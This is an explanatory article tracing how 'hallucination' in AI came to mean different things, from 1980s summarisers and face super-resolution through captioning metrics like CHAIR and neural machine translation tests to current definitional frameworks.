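# How the meaning of "hallucination" in AI changed, from image captioning and machine translation to chatbots and regulation

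## What a definition of hallucination has to settle

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" usually means content that a system generates without adequate support, such as a birthday that a chatbot invents or an event in a summary that the original article never mentions. The word comes from psychology, where it means a perception with no matching external stimulus. Researchers took it from image processing to captioning, machine translation, summarisation and finally chat assistants, adapting its meaning to each task. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the term across fields, found no formal and consistent definition, and in October 2026 *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Kim, Gal and colleagues, found that researchers still used the word inconsistently. Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on several decisions that the person judging it often leaves unstated.

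### How a model generates text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule then picks one, for instance the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text and the computation runs again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

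$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) call this conditional generation, because each new token depends on the prompt (the text the user supplies) and on what the model has already generated. Nothing in the basic loop compares the finished sentence with a document or with the world, so the same computation produces both true and false sentences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace errors to fitting a probability distribution to language rather than to the word-by-word procedure itself. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

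The condition varies from task to task. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) lists the usual ones: a document in summarisation, an image in captioning, the conversation so far in dialogue, and nothing when a model simply continues a text. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish directed generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of an input (translation is the clearest case), from open-ended generation, where many continuations would do. A chat assistant often switches between the two. A user can paste in an article and ask for a summary, then ask a question without supplying a document.

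An output's source is the input it ought to convey or stay within. Reference is a wider term for whatever a judge compares the output with, which may be the source, the facts of the world, the training data or the earlier conversation. Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the facts. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the year is faithful but not factual. Silently correcting the year would make the summary factual but not faithful. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but they note that some earlier researchers treated the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing.

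### The choices behind a verdict

The rest of the definition depends on which reference the output is checked against. Ji and colleagues say the most inclusive and standard definition of hallucination is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", so they have to specify the source for each task. For a summary, it is the article. For text generated from data, it is a table or a set of records. For dialogue, it is the conversation or some outside knowledge, and researchers tolerate more invention there because a chat partner should also be engaging.

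For an essay or an answer to an unrestricted question, there may be no source to name. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) argues that it is hard to say what input such a text expresses. Treating the entire training data as the input is a problem because those data contradict themselves, and classical logic gives no useful account of what follows from a contradiction. Kalai and colleagues nonetheless mention a common definition under which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is not hallucinating under that definition, but it is if its output is judged against the facts.

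The user's instruction can also be the reference against which an output is judged. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead replies that the capital is Paris. The survey classifies this answer as a hallucination, although it is true, because it departs from the request.

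Definitions differ on whether a hallucination must be false. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. For those who judge output against a source, truth may be irrelevant, and the hard case is content that is unsupported but true. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which sets out rules for people who label errors in image descriptions, treats a description as a hallucination when it is more specific than the image allows. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts if the image shows a generic tropical beach, and as the rule is worded, it would count even if the photo was taken in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" does not count if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

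By contrast, the annotation rules in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) use "hallucination" only for invented information that does not contradict the input, and record contradictions separately. Many researchers call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one, so the 2023 rules count only the extrinsic kind as hallucination.

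Literal truth may also be too weak a test. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a generated basketball report in which Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, even if the statement is literally true.

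A definition also has to settle whether it matters how the output is worded. Ji and colleagues observe that hallucinated text gives an impression of fluency, which is part of why the psychological word seemed apt, yet their definition also includes nonsense. Kim and colleagues think fluency is no longer a useful criterion, because nearly everything a current model produces is fluent. They instead require confidence, by which they mean only that the response does not explicitly express uncertainty. A wrong answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe" therefore falls outside their definition. Because they consider only the wording, a flatly worded answer can meet this requirement even if the model assigned it a low probability.

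### Writing the choices down

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from December 2025, revised in June 2026, proposes a notation in which an evaluator has to state most of these decisions. In its opening example, a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

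Their framework has four components:

- A reference world model $W$ fixes what is true for the task. Formally it consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules for which combinations are admissible. In practice it can be a document, a database or a simulator.
- A view function $V$ selects the part of that world that the model can observe for a given input $x$.
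- A conflict policy $P$ settles which source of information prevails when two disagree.
- A truth function $T_{W,P}$ assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown.

Let $C(y)$ be the set of separate claims in an output $y$. The output is a hallucination exactly when at least one of them is false:

$$\exists\, c\in C(y)\ \text{ such that }\ T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

The Holmes answer contains two claims, and the researchers reach opposite verdicts because they assume different worlds and policies. The summarisation researcher treats the passage as the only authority and doesn't allow outside knowledge to override it, while the question-answering researcher lets the facts override the passage.

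| Claim in the answer | Passage as reference world | Facts as reference world |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| Verdict | Hallucination | No hallucination |

In both columns, the model receives the passage and the question. The two researchers could agree on every fact about the model and its answer and still disagree about whether to call the answer a hallucination.

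This helps explain how a model can improve on a test of summaries and get worse on a test of factual accuracy, since the two tests use different worlds. It also separates hallucination from other failures. Liu and colleagues describe a software agent that must submit a payment form on a web page with a "Confirm Payment" button. If the agent tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist, it is hallucinating, because its output implies a false claim about the page. An agent that describes the page correctly and then chooses a poor action has made a planning error.

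The view function is most useful where an evaluator can vary it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from grid-shaped game worlds, chess positions and records of command-line work. Software tracks the true state, so no human has to label the answers. In the grid worlds, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an overall hallucination rate of 5.0%, but the rate ranged from 0.4% on questions about things directly in view to 25.3% on questions that required working out the consequences of an action.

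The definition may not be as unified as its title implies, particularly in how it treats unsupported additions. In another of the worked examples, a model invents a capital and a population of two million for Freedonia, the fictional country of a Marx Brothers film. The capital is false because the retrieved document states that Freedonia has none. The population is only unknown, and under the definition an unknown claim does not make an output a hallucination, though it would under the labelling rule for the Thai beach. An evaluator can resolve this difference by treating anything the source does not state as false (logicians call this a closed-world assumption), but then even a true addition to a summary must be labelled "false". The framework lets the evaluator record this choice but does not specify which option to take.

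*HalluWorld* itself runs into the same problem with the definition. Some of its questions have "can't determine" as the right answer, for example because the model has not observed the room in question. If a model guesses and happens to be right, its claim about the reference world is true, but the scoring would apparently still count it as a hallucination.

The evaluator also has to break the output into claims, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a design decision. How this is done can change the verdict. The basketball report passes if the extracted claim is "Thomas scored 15 points" but fails if it is "Thomas scored 15 points for the Grizzlies". Reiter mentions a medical summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer". If nobody knows which is right, each claim taken alone is unknown and the summary passes, but the two combined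 into one claim are false because they contradict each other. Vague words cause a simpler problem. Readers disagreed about whether a sentence on a basketball team's "frontcourt" was a hallucination, because some took the word to mean two players and others three.

Hedged claims need their own rules. "X is likely true" falls outside the framework unless the model gives something testable, such as a probability. For open questions, someone must also build the reference world, and Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded and dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The verdict then depends on whether the claim is consistent with that reference. They concede that the policy for resolving conflicts between good sources may be subjective.

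### Six test outputs

Six constructed cases show where definitions part ways.

- (a) A translation program receives the German for "The ferry leaves at seven" and returns, in good English, "The committee approved next year's budget."
- (b) The program receives the same sentence and returns "The ferry leaves the ferry leaves the ferry leaves", and so on until it reaches its length limit.
- (c) An article reports that a strike has closed the Eiffel Tower. The summary is accurate and adds that the tower opened in 1889, which is true and which the article does not mention.
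- (d) A user with no document at hand asks a chatbot for a little-known scientist's birthday. The chatbot replies "7 March", with no hedge. The real date is in October.
- (e) The chatbot receives the same question and replies that it does not know.
- (f) The transcript of a medical consultation records an allergy to penicillin. Every statement in the summary is correct, and the summary does not mention the allergy.

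Outputs (a) and (b) both fail to convey the source, but only (a) would pass for a normal sentence. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) uses that difference to classify speech recognition errors. It counts fabricated content as hallucination, but a repetitive string such as "ay ay ay ay" as a "non-hallucination error". Output (d) is based on a real trial in which Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

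Only output (f) raises the question of whether leaving something out can be a hallucination. In an analysis by Dušek and Kasner that van Deemter discusses, hallucination occurs when the output does not follow from the input, and omission when the input does not follow from the output. If the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant, "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" is a hallucination and "an Italian restaurant" is an omission. The omission test has to be looser for summaries, which leave things out by design, and somebody has to decide what was too important to drop.

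Medical writers differ on whether an omission counts as a hallucination. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination, while *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines the two separately. *Beyond human ears*, on software that drafts clinical notes, observes that reported hallucination rates depend on this choice, among others. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. A reader who sees only the hallucination rate would miss the more common failure.

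Whether an error is a false statement or an omission also depends on the note's exact wording. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a case in which the software recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers classed this as incorrect content rather than missing information, since the note contained a false statement. Output (f) contains no false statement, though a doctor may well infer one from the omission. In van Deemter's example, people who hear a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane similarly infer that none is coming.

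## Invented detail in images, from useful technique to captioning error

The earliest use of "hallucination" in computing that historians have found so far concerns text, not images. Tait's Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Automatic summarising of English texts* (December 1982), describes Scrabble, a program that summarised short English texts. Programs of this kind compared each text with stored patterns, in which a designer had written down what usually happens in a situation such as a visit to a supermarket. If the program matched a text to the wrong pattern, it could report events that the text did not contain.

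*Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024), an essay on the term's history, quotes Tait's phrase "the hallucination of matches". Tait used it for a fault in FRUMP, an earlier program from Yale University, which fitted a text to its patterns "regardless of what the input text actually says". Tait was bothered most that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty when this happened, and thought it would probably be better if the program produced no analysis and reported that it could not process the text, a response now called abstention.

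Scrabble reduced the problem by testing several patterns at once. Tait's conference paper from the same year, *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, works through a story in which Jack takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in a basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" calls up three patterns: eating in a restaurant, shopping at a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. After each sentence, the program drops any pattern that has missed more of the story than it has predicted. It drops the restaurant pattern after the first sentence. The kitchen pattern predicts the first sentence but misses the next two, so the program drops it at the end, leaving only the supermarket pattern. A program that had chosen the kitchen pattern at the start might have reported that Jack prepared a meal.

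In early work on images, by contrast, hallucination was a goal. In a California Institute of Technology thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) tried to clean up fingerprint images so that a computer could find the points where ridges branch or end. Sweat pores and smudged ridges create false points of this kind. Mjolsness planned to build a neural network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, then modify it so that a noisy print would produce a similar but clean one. Mjolsness used "hallucination" only for producing patterns from random input, when there is no real print for the output to misrepresent. The method later worked on idealised one-dimensional slices of fingerprints, but Mjolsness did not achieve a satisfactory two-dimensional network.

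### How a program hallucinates a face

*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) applied the word to enlarging photographs. Baker and Kanade had described the method in a technical report in September 1999. Surveillance cameras cover wide areas, so a face may occupy only 12 by 16 pixels. They wanted to enlarge such an image to 96 by 128 pixels, and wrote that the additional pixels are "in effect, hallucinated".

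The small image does not contain enough information to determine the large one. In their model, each pixel in the small image is the average of a block of 64 pixels in the large one, plus some camera noise. The program must therefore work out 12,288 brightness values from 192. If a block averages to mid-grey, it might be grey throughout, or half black and half white with a sharp edge between them. Many different faces would shrink to the same small image.

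Baker and Kanade used photographs of other people to choose among these possibilities:

1. They took 596 frontal photographs of 278 people, marked the eyes and the tip of the nose by hand, and aligned the faces so that each feature fell in roughly the same place.
2. The program shrank each photograph in stages. At every stage it recorded local features, chiefly how sharply the brightness changed in each direction.
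3. For each location in a new small image, the program searched the shrunken training photographs for the one with the most similar features at that location.
4. It copied the fine brightness changes from the full-size version of that photograph. One person might supply the corner of an eye and another the edge of the lip.
5. It then computed a single large image that agreed as well as possible with both the small image and the copied changes.

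The last step finds the large image $G$ that minimises a sum of two penalties. In compact notation, with $L$ for the small image, $A$ for the operation that shrinks an image and $g$ for the copied brightness changes, it is

$$\hat G=\arg\min_{G}\left[\frac{\lVert L-AG\rVert^2}{2\sigma_\eta^2}+\frac{\lVert \nabla G-g\rVert^2}{2\sigma_\nabla^2}\right]$$

Here $\nabla G$ stands for the brightness changes in $G$. The left-hand penalty grows as the large image, once shrunk, differs more from the input. The right-hand penalty grows as the large image's fine detail differs more from the detail the program copied. The two $\sigma$ values set how much error to expect in each comparison, and so how much each penalty counts.

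Baker and Kanade wanted their program to invent detail because the usual method, interpolation, produced blurry images. Interpolation fills in each new pixel from its neighbours, without using any knowledge of faces. They tested both methods by shrinking 100 photographs of faces fourfold, enlarging them again and comparing the results with the originals. With about 5,000 training samples, including slightly shifted copies of the photographs, their program almost never did worse than interpolation. It lost this advantage on other subjects, performing about the same as interpolation on random images and worse on a set consisting mostly of outdoor scenes.

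The added detail is extrinsic, since the small image neither supports nor contradicts it. Baker and Kanade judged it against the original photograph instead, and by that standard much of it was right. "No new information has been added", they wrote, so in theory a face recognition program could do equally well on the small image. They listed as a benefit that a person asked whether they had seen the face before would be "much more confident" when shown the larger version. For an eyewitness, that could be a drawback, because some of the detail behind the confidence comes from photographs of other people.

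### Disagreement over the origin

Histories of the term begin in different places. Ji and colleagues trace it to computer vision, while Liu and colleagues start with machine translation. Pearson describes a third account, by the language columnist Ben Zimmer, which starts with a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and then moves to a 2018 paper on translation.

Tait's dissertation is older than all of these, but that does not show it influenced them. Pearson found no direct citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's work, and concludes that computer scientists "coined and recoined" the word, with separate lines of use for text and images. The dates fit that view better than a single origin. The familiar story of a useful technique whose name became a complaint roughly fits images, but the first known use for text already described a fault.

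Pearson thinks the image-processing sense of "hallucination" would serve the public better today. When a program enlarges a face, it produces every added pixel by the same process, whether or not the pixel is right, and Pearson argues that a chatbot likewise produces true and false statements by the same process. That description is fair, but it leaves no word to distinguish a correct birthday from one the chatbot invented. Baker and Kanade did not need such a word because they could measure the error against the original photograph.

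### Objects that are not in the picture

An image-captioning model generates a sentence describing a photograph. The user wants to know what is in the photograph, so detail borrowed from similar scenes becomes an error. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a precise measure of this error. The paper cited earlier evidence that human judges cared more about whether a caption was correct than how specific it was. Preferences varied among people with impaired vision, but many valued correctness over completeness.

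Their measure is called CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. One version counts objects and the other counts sentences. Suppose that a model's captions mention $M$ objects in total, of which $H$ are absent from the images, and that $S_H$ of its $S$ sentences mention at least one absent object. Then

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{H}{M},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{S_H}{S}$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. Rohrbach and colleagues worked with MSCOCO, a collection of photographs for which people have written captions and outlined objects. A program converts each word of a generated caption to the singular and uses a list of synonyms to assign it to one of 80 object types, so that "player" becomes "person". It does not count "hot dog" as a mention of a dog. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither among the outlined objects nor in the human captions.

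Both kinds of evidence are necessary. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables" in their captions. People also often leave objects out of their captions. When the researchers used only one of the two, the measured hallucination rate went up, and many of the additional "hallucinations" were objects that really were in the image.

The following example uses one caption from the study and three constructed ones.

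| Caption | Objects counted | Not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A cat on a bed | cat, bed | none |
| A dog with a frisbee under an umbrella, next to a chair | dog, frisbee, umbrella, chair | umbrella, chair |
| A man on a beach | person | none |

The captions mention ten objects, three of which are not in the images, so CHAIR$_i$ is 3/10, or 30%. Two of the four captions mention an absent object, so CHAIR$_s$ is 50%. The third caption has two errors but counts only once in the sentence score.

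Rohrbach and colleagues applied the measure to a range of captioning models. On the standard MSCOCO test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions included a hallucinated object, depending on the model and its training. Of all the objects mentioned in the captions, 5.4% to 12.9% were hallucinated. Rates generally rose on a harder test, in which the photographs combined objects in ways absent from the training captions. For a model called TopDown, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

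At the time, researchers usually judged captions by how closely they matched captions people had written for the same image. Models with higher scores tended to hallucinate less, but there were important exceptions. The caption with the imaginary bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, one of the standard similarity scores, while a caption that said only that a woman was talking on a cell phone scored 0.54. Matching the human wording elsewhere can raise a caption's score more than mentioning one absent object lowers it.

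Training a model to raise its CIDEr score could therefore make it hallucinate more. Five models appear in the study both with ordinary training and with "self-critical" training, which optimises CIDEr directly:

| Model | CIDEr: ordinary → self-critical | Captions with a hallucinated object: ordinary → self-critical |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
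| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

CIDEr scores improved for all five models, but hallucination increased in three of them. All three had an attention mechanism, which lets a model focus on particular regions of the image. Anyone choosing between the two versions of TopDown by CIDEr alone would have picked the one that hallucinated far more often.

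The researchers also asked people to rate captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with these ratings, and adding the sentence version of CHAIR raised it to 0.321. The gain is modest, but the researchers saw similar gains with the two other standard scores they tried. Mentions of absent objects evidently explain only part of what people dislike in a caption.

To look for causes, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the captioning errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one case a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The word-only model's top prediction was "fork", while the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Among variants of TopDown,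 those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word-only model's predictions. In almost every model, the most commonly invented object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top". As in Baker and Kanade's program, patterns from other examples filled in what the model had not obtained from the image.

One invented object can also change the rest of a sentence. For example, an invented cat could lead to an invented chair. The researchers compared TopDown's captions with those from a version that could not name any listed object missing from the image. Where the original model had named an absent object, the words after it differed 47.3% of the time.

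### What CHAIR leaves out

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that CHAIR can recognise only objects in a predefined set of categories. "Beach" is not one of the 80 types in MSCOCO, so CHAIR would not flag "A man on a beach" even if the man were standing in a car park. It would also miss a blue shirt described as green, a cup described as being on the wrong side of a plate, or two dogs described as three.

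Vague captions also do well. For one photograph of an animal with a frisbee, TopDown wrongly called the animal a cat but correctly mentioned the frisbee. The restricted version wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground", which removes the hallucination but omits the frisbee. Rohrbach and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended investigating measures that account for important objects a caption leaves out.

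Ji and colleagues apply the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination to objects. An object is extrinsic if the image can't establish whether it exists. CHAIR does not distinguish the two kinds. Suppose a caption mentions a chair that might be hidden behind a table, and neither the outlines nor the human captions include a chair. CHAIR counts the chair as hallucinated because it in effect treats these annotations as a complete record of the scene.

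Researchers still use CHAIR, but on much longer texts. The captions in the 2018 study averaged about nine words. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe an image in detail and allows up to 512 tokens. It also computes CHAIR$_s$ over whole captions, which made no difference when a caption was a single sentence but makes a large one for a paragraph. Suppose that each object mentioned has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others. The chance that a caption with $n$ objects contains at least one hallucination is

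$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

CHAIR$_s$ measures the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, and errors are independent, a caption that mentions three objects has about a 14% chance of including an invented one. With twenty objects, the chance is about 64%. Real errors are not independent, but longer captions still give the model more chances to invent an object. A CHAIR$_s$ figure from 2018 is therefore not comparable with one from 2026 unless the captions are of similar length.

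### Broader definitions for vision-language models

Current vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can answer questions about a picture as well as caption it, so definitions of hallucination have expanded. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* recounts that early classifications covered objects, attributes and relations. In 2024, one group of researchers added invented events and another distinguished up to eight classes. The 2026 study's own annotation rules use five labels: invention, mischaracterisation, misread text, miscounting and "other". Under these rules, a van described as a bus is a mischaracterisation because the van is in the picture, whereas CHAIR would record the bus as an object missing from the picture.

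The rules also cover any claim that is "more specific than it should be, given the provided image", such as the Thai beach mentioned earlier. Whether annotators should mark a claim depends on how much a viewer may reasonably infer from the image. If a caption calls a man a teacher, they should mark "teacher" unless the image makes it very clear, such as by showing him in front of a classroom of students. They should mark "Mexican" in a description of a Mexican restaurant if nothing visible identifies the food. But they should accept the claim that a man is sad because he lost his job if the image shows his expression, a termination notice and a box of his office belongings.

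Hedged claims are harder to classify. According to the study's main text, annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, because hedging is desirable. But the detailed rules exempt only the hedging phrase, and the claim it qualifies still needs visual support. On that reading, an annotator could still mark "Thailand" in "it looks like a beach in Thailand".

An automatic judge in the same study used a narrower definition. The researchers asked Gemma 3, a Google model, to label outputs before people saw them. They say its instructions closely match the human rules, but the prompt opens by defining hallucinations as statements that contradict the image. Naming "Thailand" for a generic tropical beach does not contradict the image, so it falls outside that definition, although the human rules count it as a hallucination. On a random sample of outputs, the judge missed many hallucinations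 that people had marked. The difference in wording may have contributed, although the study does not test this.

Annotators following the same rules also disagreed. Their agreement on whether an output contained any hallucination was 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.57 for texts in which human writers had deliberately planted an error. Annotators who agreed on the type of error could still disagree about how much of the text it covered. In one French example, a model said that a black sheep was grazing, and all three annotators labelled this an invention. The rules told them to mark only the minimum text that would need changing. One marked four separate stretches, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked the entire answer.

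## Translations unrelated to their source

In machine translation, "hallucination" came to mean a translation that reads well but has little or nothing to do with the source. Translation researchers rate fluency (whether the output reads like normal text) separately from adequacy (whether it conveys what the source means). Until the mid-2010s, most translation programs were statistical systems, which tended to produce broken text when they failed, so a reader could see that something had gone wrong. The neural systems that replaced them could produce fluent text that did not convey the source's meaning.

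### Fluent and wrong

The usual statistical system looked up likely translations for each short phrase of the source, put them in order and kept track of which source words it had covered. A neural system generates the translation token by token, as a language model does, and each token depends on both the source and the tokens before it. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, point out that no explicit mechanism makes the system cover the whole source. If a source sentence is unlike those in the training data, the system may in effect ignore it and continue with whatever usually follows the words it has produced.

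Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a neural and a statistical system on each of five kinds of text and tested them on the other kinds. One test sentence, from film subtitles, was "Schaue um dich herum", German for "Look around you". Four of the five pairs of systems translated it as follows:

| Training texts | Neural system | Statistical system |
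|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

Readers can tell that two of the statistical translations failed because they contain leftover German, but "Take heed of your own souls" shows no such sign of failure. Koehn and Knowles were particularly concerned that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text. However, one neural output is gibberish, and the statistical output "And you see" is passable English.

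Neural systems failed in the same way when they had too little training data. Koehn and Knowles trained an English–Spanish system on about 400,000 words and gave it a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election. The Spanish output was about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 16 times as much data, the output was about a strategy to counter Obama's re-election, but the strategy was Syrian instead of Republican.

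Müller and colleagues measured how often this happened. They trained neural and statistical systems on medical texts, then tested them on medicine, law, software, the Koran and subtitles. One of the researchers rated 100 sentences of each kind without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. On the non-medical texts, 35% of neural translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of statistical ones. The neural system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment.

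On medical text the rates were 2% for the neural system and 1% for the statistical one. The rate was also 2% for human translations mixed in as a check, so a difference of about one percentage point means little. BLEU, the standard quality score, would not have revealed the problem. It measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the unfamiliar texts the neural system averaged 11.7 and the statistical one 11.8.

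Training may be part of the cause. A neural system usually learns to predict each word of a translation from the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Wang and Sennrich found that this mismatch contributes to hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text.

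The papers on neural translation do not support the claim, made in some histories of the word, that it was already used for errors in statistical translation in the 2000s. The earlier reports of fluent but unrelated output that Müller and colleagues listed all concerned neural systems, and the oldest was from 2016. Statistical systems did occasionally produce such sentences, so someone may well have used the word earlier, but the researchers who established its current sense do not appear to have taken it from work on those systems.

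By March 2018 the word was also in use outside research papers, when a post on the linguistics blog Language Log titled "AI Hallucinations" (also the title of a later review) applied it to Google Translate. The program could turn random strings of vowels or Thai characters into more or less sensible English sentences. Such input has no correct translation, so the adequacy of the output is hard to define. The blogger wanted the program to react as a person would, with something like "Excuse me, what did you say?", which is close to what Tait had wanted from a summariser in 1982.

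### A definition made of test scores

The paper that gave the term its technical meaning in translation is by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. Later researchers usually cite it as Lee et al., after Katherine Lee. Its abstract defines hallucinations as highly pathological translations "completely untethered from the source material". To find them, the researchers used a test, which the study notes *Hallucination* describe in detail:

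1. Translate a sentence and compare the result with a human translation. If the similarity score is 0.09 or lower, discard the sentence, because the model translates it badly anyway.
2. Insert one extra token into the source sentence. The token may be common, rare, of middling frequency or a punctuation mark, and it may go at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or at a random point in the middle.
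3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Compare the new translation with the original one. If the score is 0.01 or lower, the new translation is a hallucination.

The score is an adjusted form of BLEU that considers only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Let $p_1$ be the share of words in the new translation that also occur in the original one, and $p_2$ the share of adjacent pairs that do. Leaving aside a penalty for short outputs, the usual BLEU formula gives

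$$\text{score}=p_1^{\,w_1}\,p_2^{\,w_2}$$

The notes give the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ as 1.0 and 0.8, but *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives them as 0.8 and 0.2.

Because the formula compares words rather than meanings, the test can label a correct translation a hallucination. Suppose that the original translation is "The ferry leaves at seven" and the new one is "The boat departs at 7". They share no pair of adjacent words, so $p_2$ is zero and so is the score, unless the program smooths out zeros. The test can also miss a hallucination. Suppose that a new translation of 20 words is unrelated to the original but shares four ordinary words with it, including the pair "of the". Then $p_1$ is 4/20 and $p_2$ is 1/19, which gives a score of about 0.02 with the weights in the notes and about 0.15 with the others, both too high for the test to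 detect the hallucination.

The researchers could reportedly make their main model hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a German–English test set when it used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The figure fell to 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations open and compares them. A small model of the newer Transformer design hallucinated about 15% of the time. The procedure allowed many different insertions for each sentence, so the percentages measure how easily someone can make a model fail, not how often an ordinary user would see a hallucination.

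Agarwal and colleagues tried several remedies. Some were standard ways to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as penalising large weights or randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Others were meant to stabilise the decoder, the part that writes the translation, but one of these, a network designed to avoid chaotic behaviour, made hallucinations considerably more common. The most effective remedy was to double the training data by adding an altered copy of every sentence. But the benefit depended on the types of token and the positions that the model had seen in training, so the model may have learned to cope with the test more than to attend to the source.

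Their definition is in practice a test, and its results do not always match the description in the abstract. The test also picked up outputs that repeated themselves, stayed largely in the source language or stopped too early, but it can't count a sentence that the model mistranslates from the start. For example, step 1 would discard the pharmacokinetics sentence because it shares no words with "But be subtle about it", yet Müller and colleagues use that sentence as their leading example of a hallucination.

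Other researchers kept the idea of a threshold and changed the rest:

- *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) inserted an unknown-word marker at the start of the output instead of in the source. On BLEU's 0–100 scale, the original translation had to score at least 20 and the new one at most 3.
- *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) inserted nothing. It compared ordinary translations with human ones and counted those that scored below 0.01.
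- *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* also used unaltered sentences, but with a threshold of 10 on the 0–100 scale, ten times as high.

The effect also depends on which token is inserted. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) inserted tokens into 200 sentences that a model had translated well. An unknown-word marker damaged the translations much more than a common Romanian word in the same positions, though it did less damage the later it came in the sentence.

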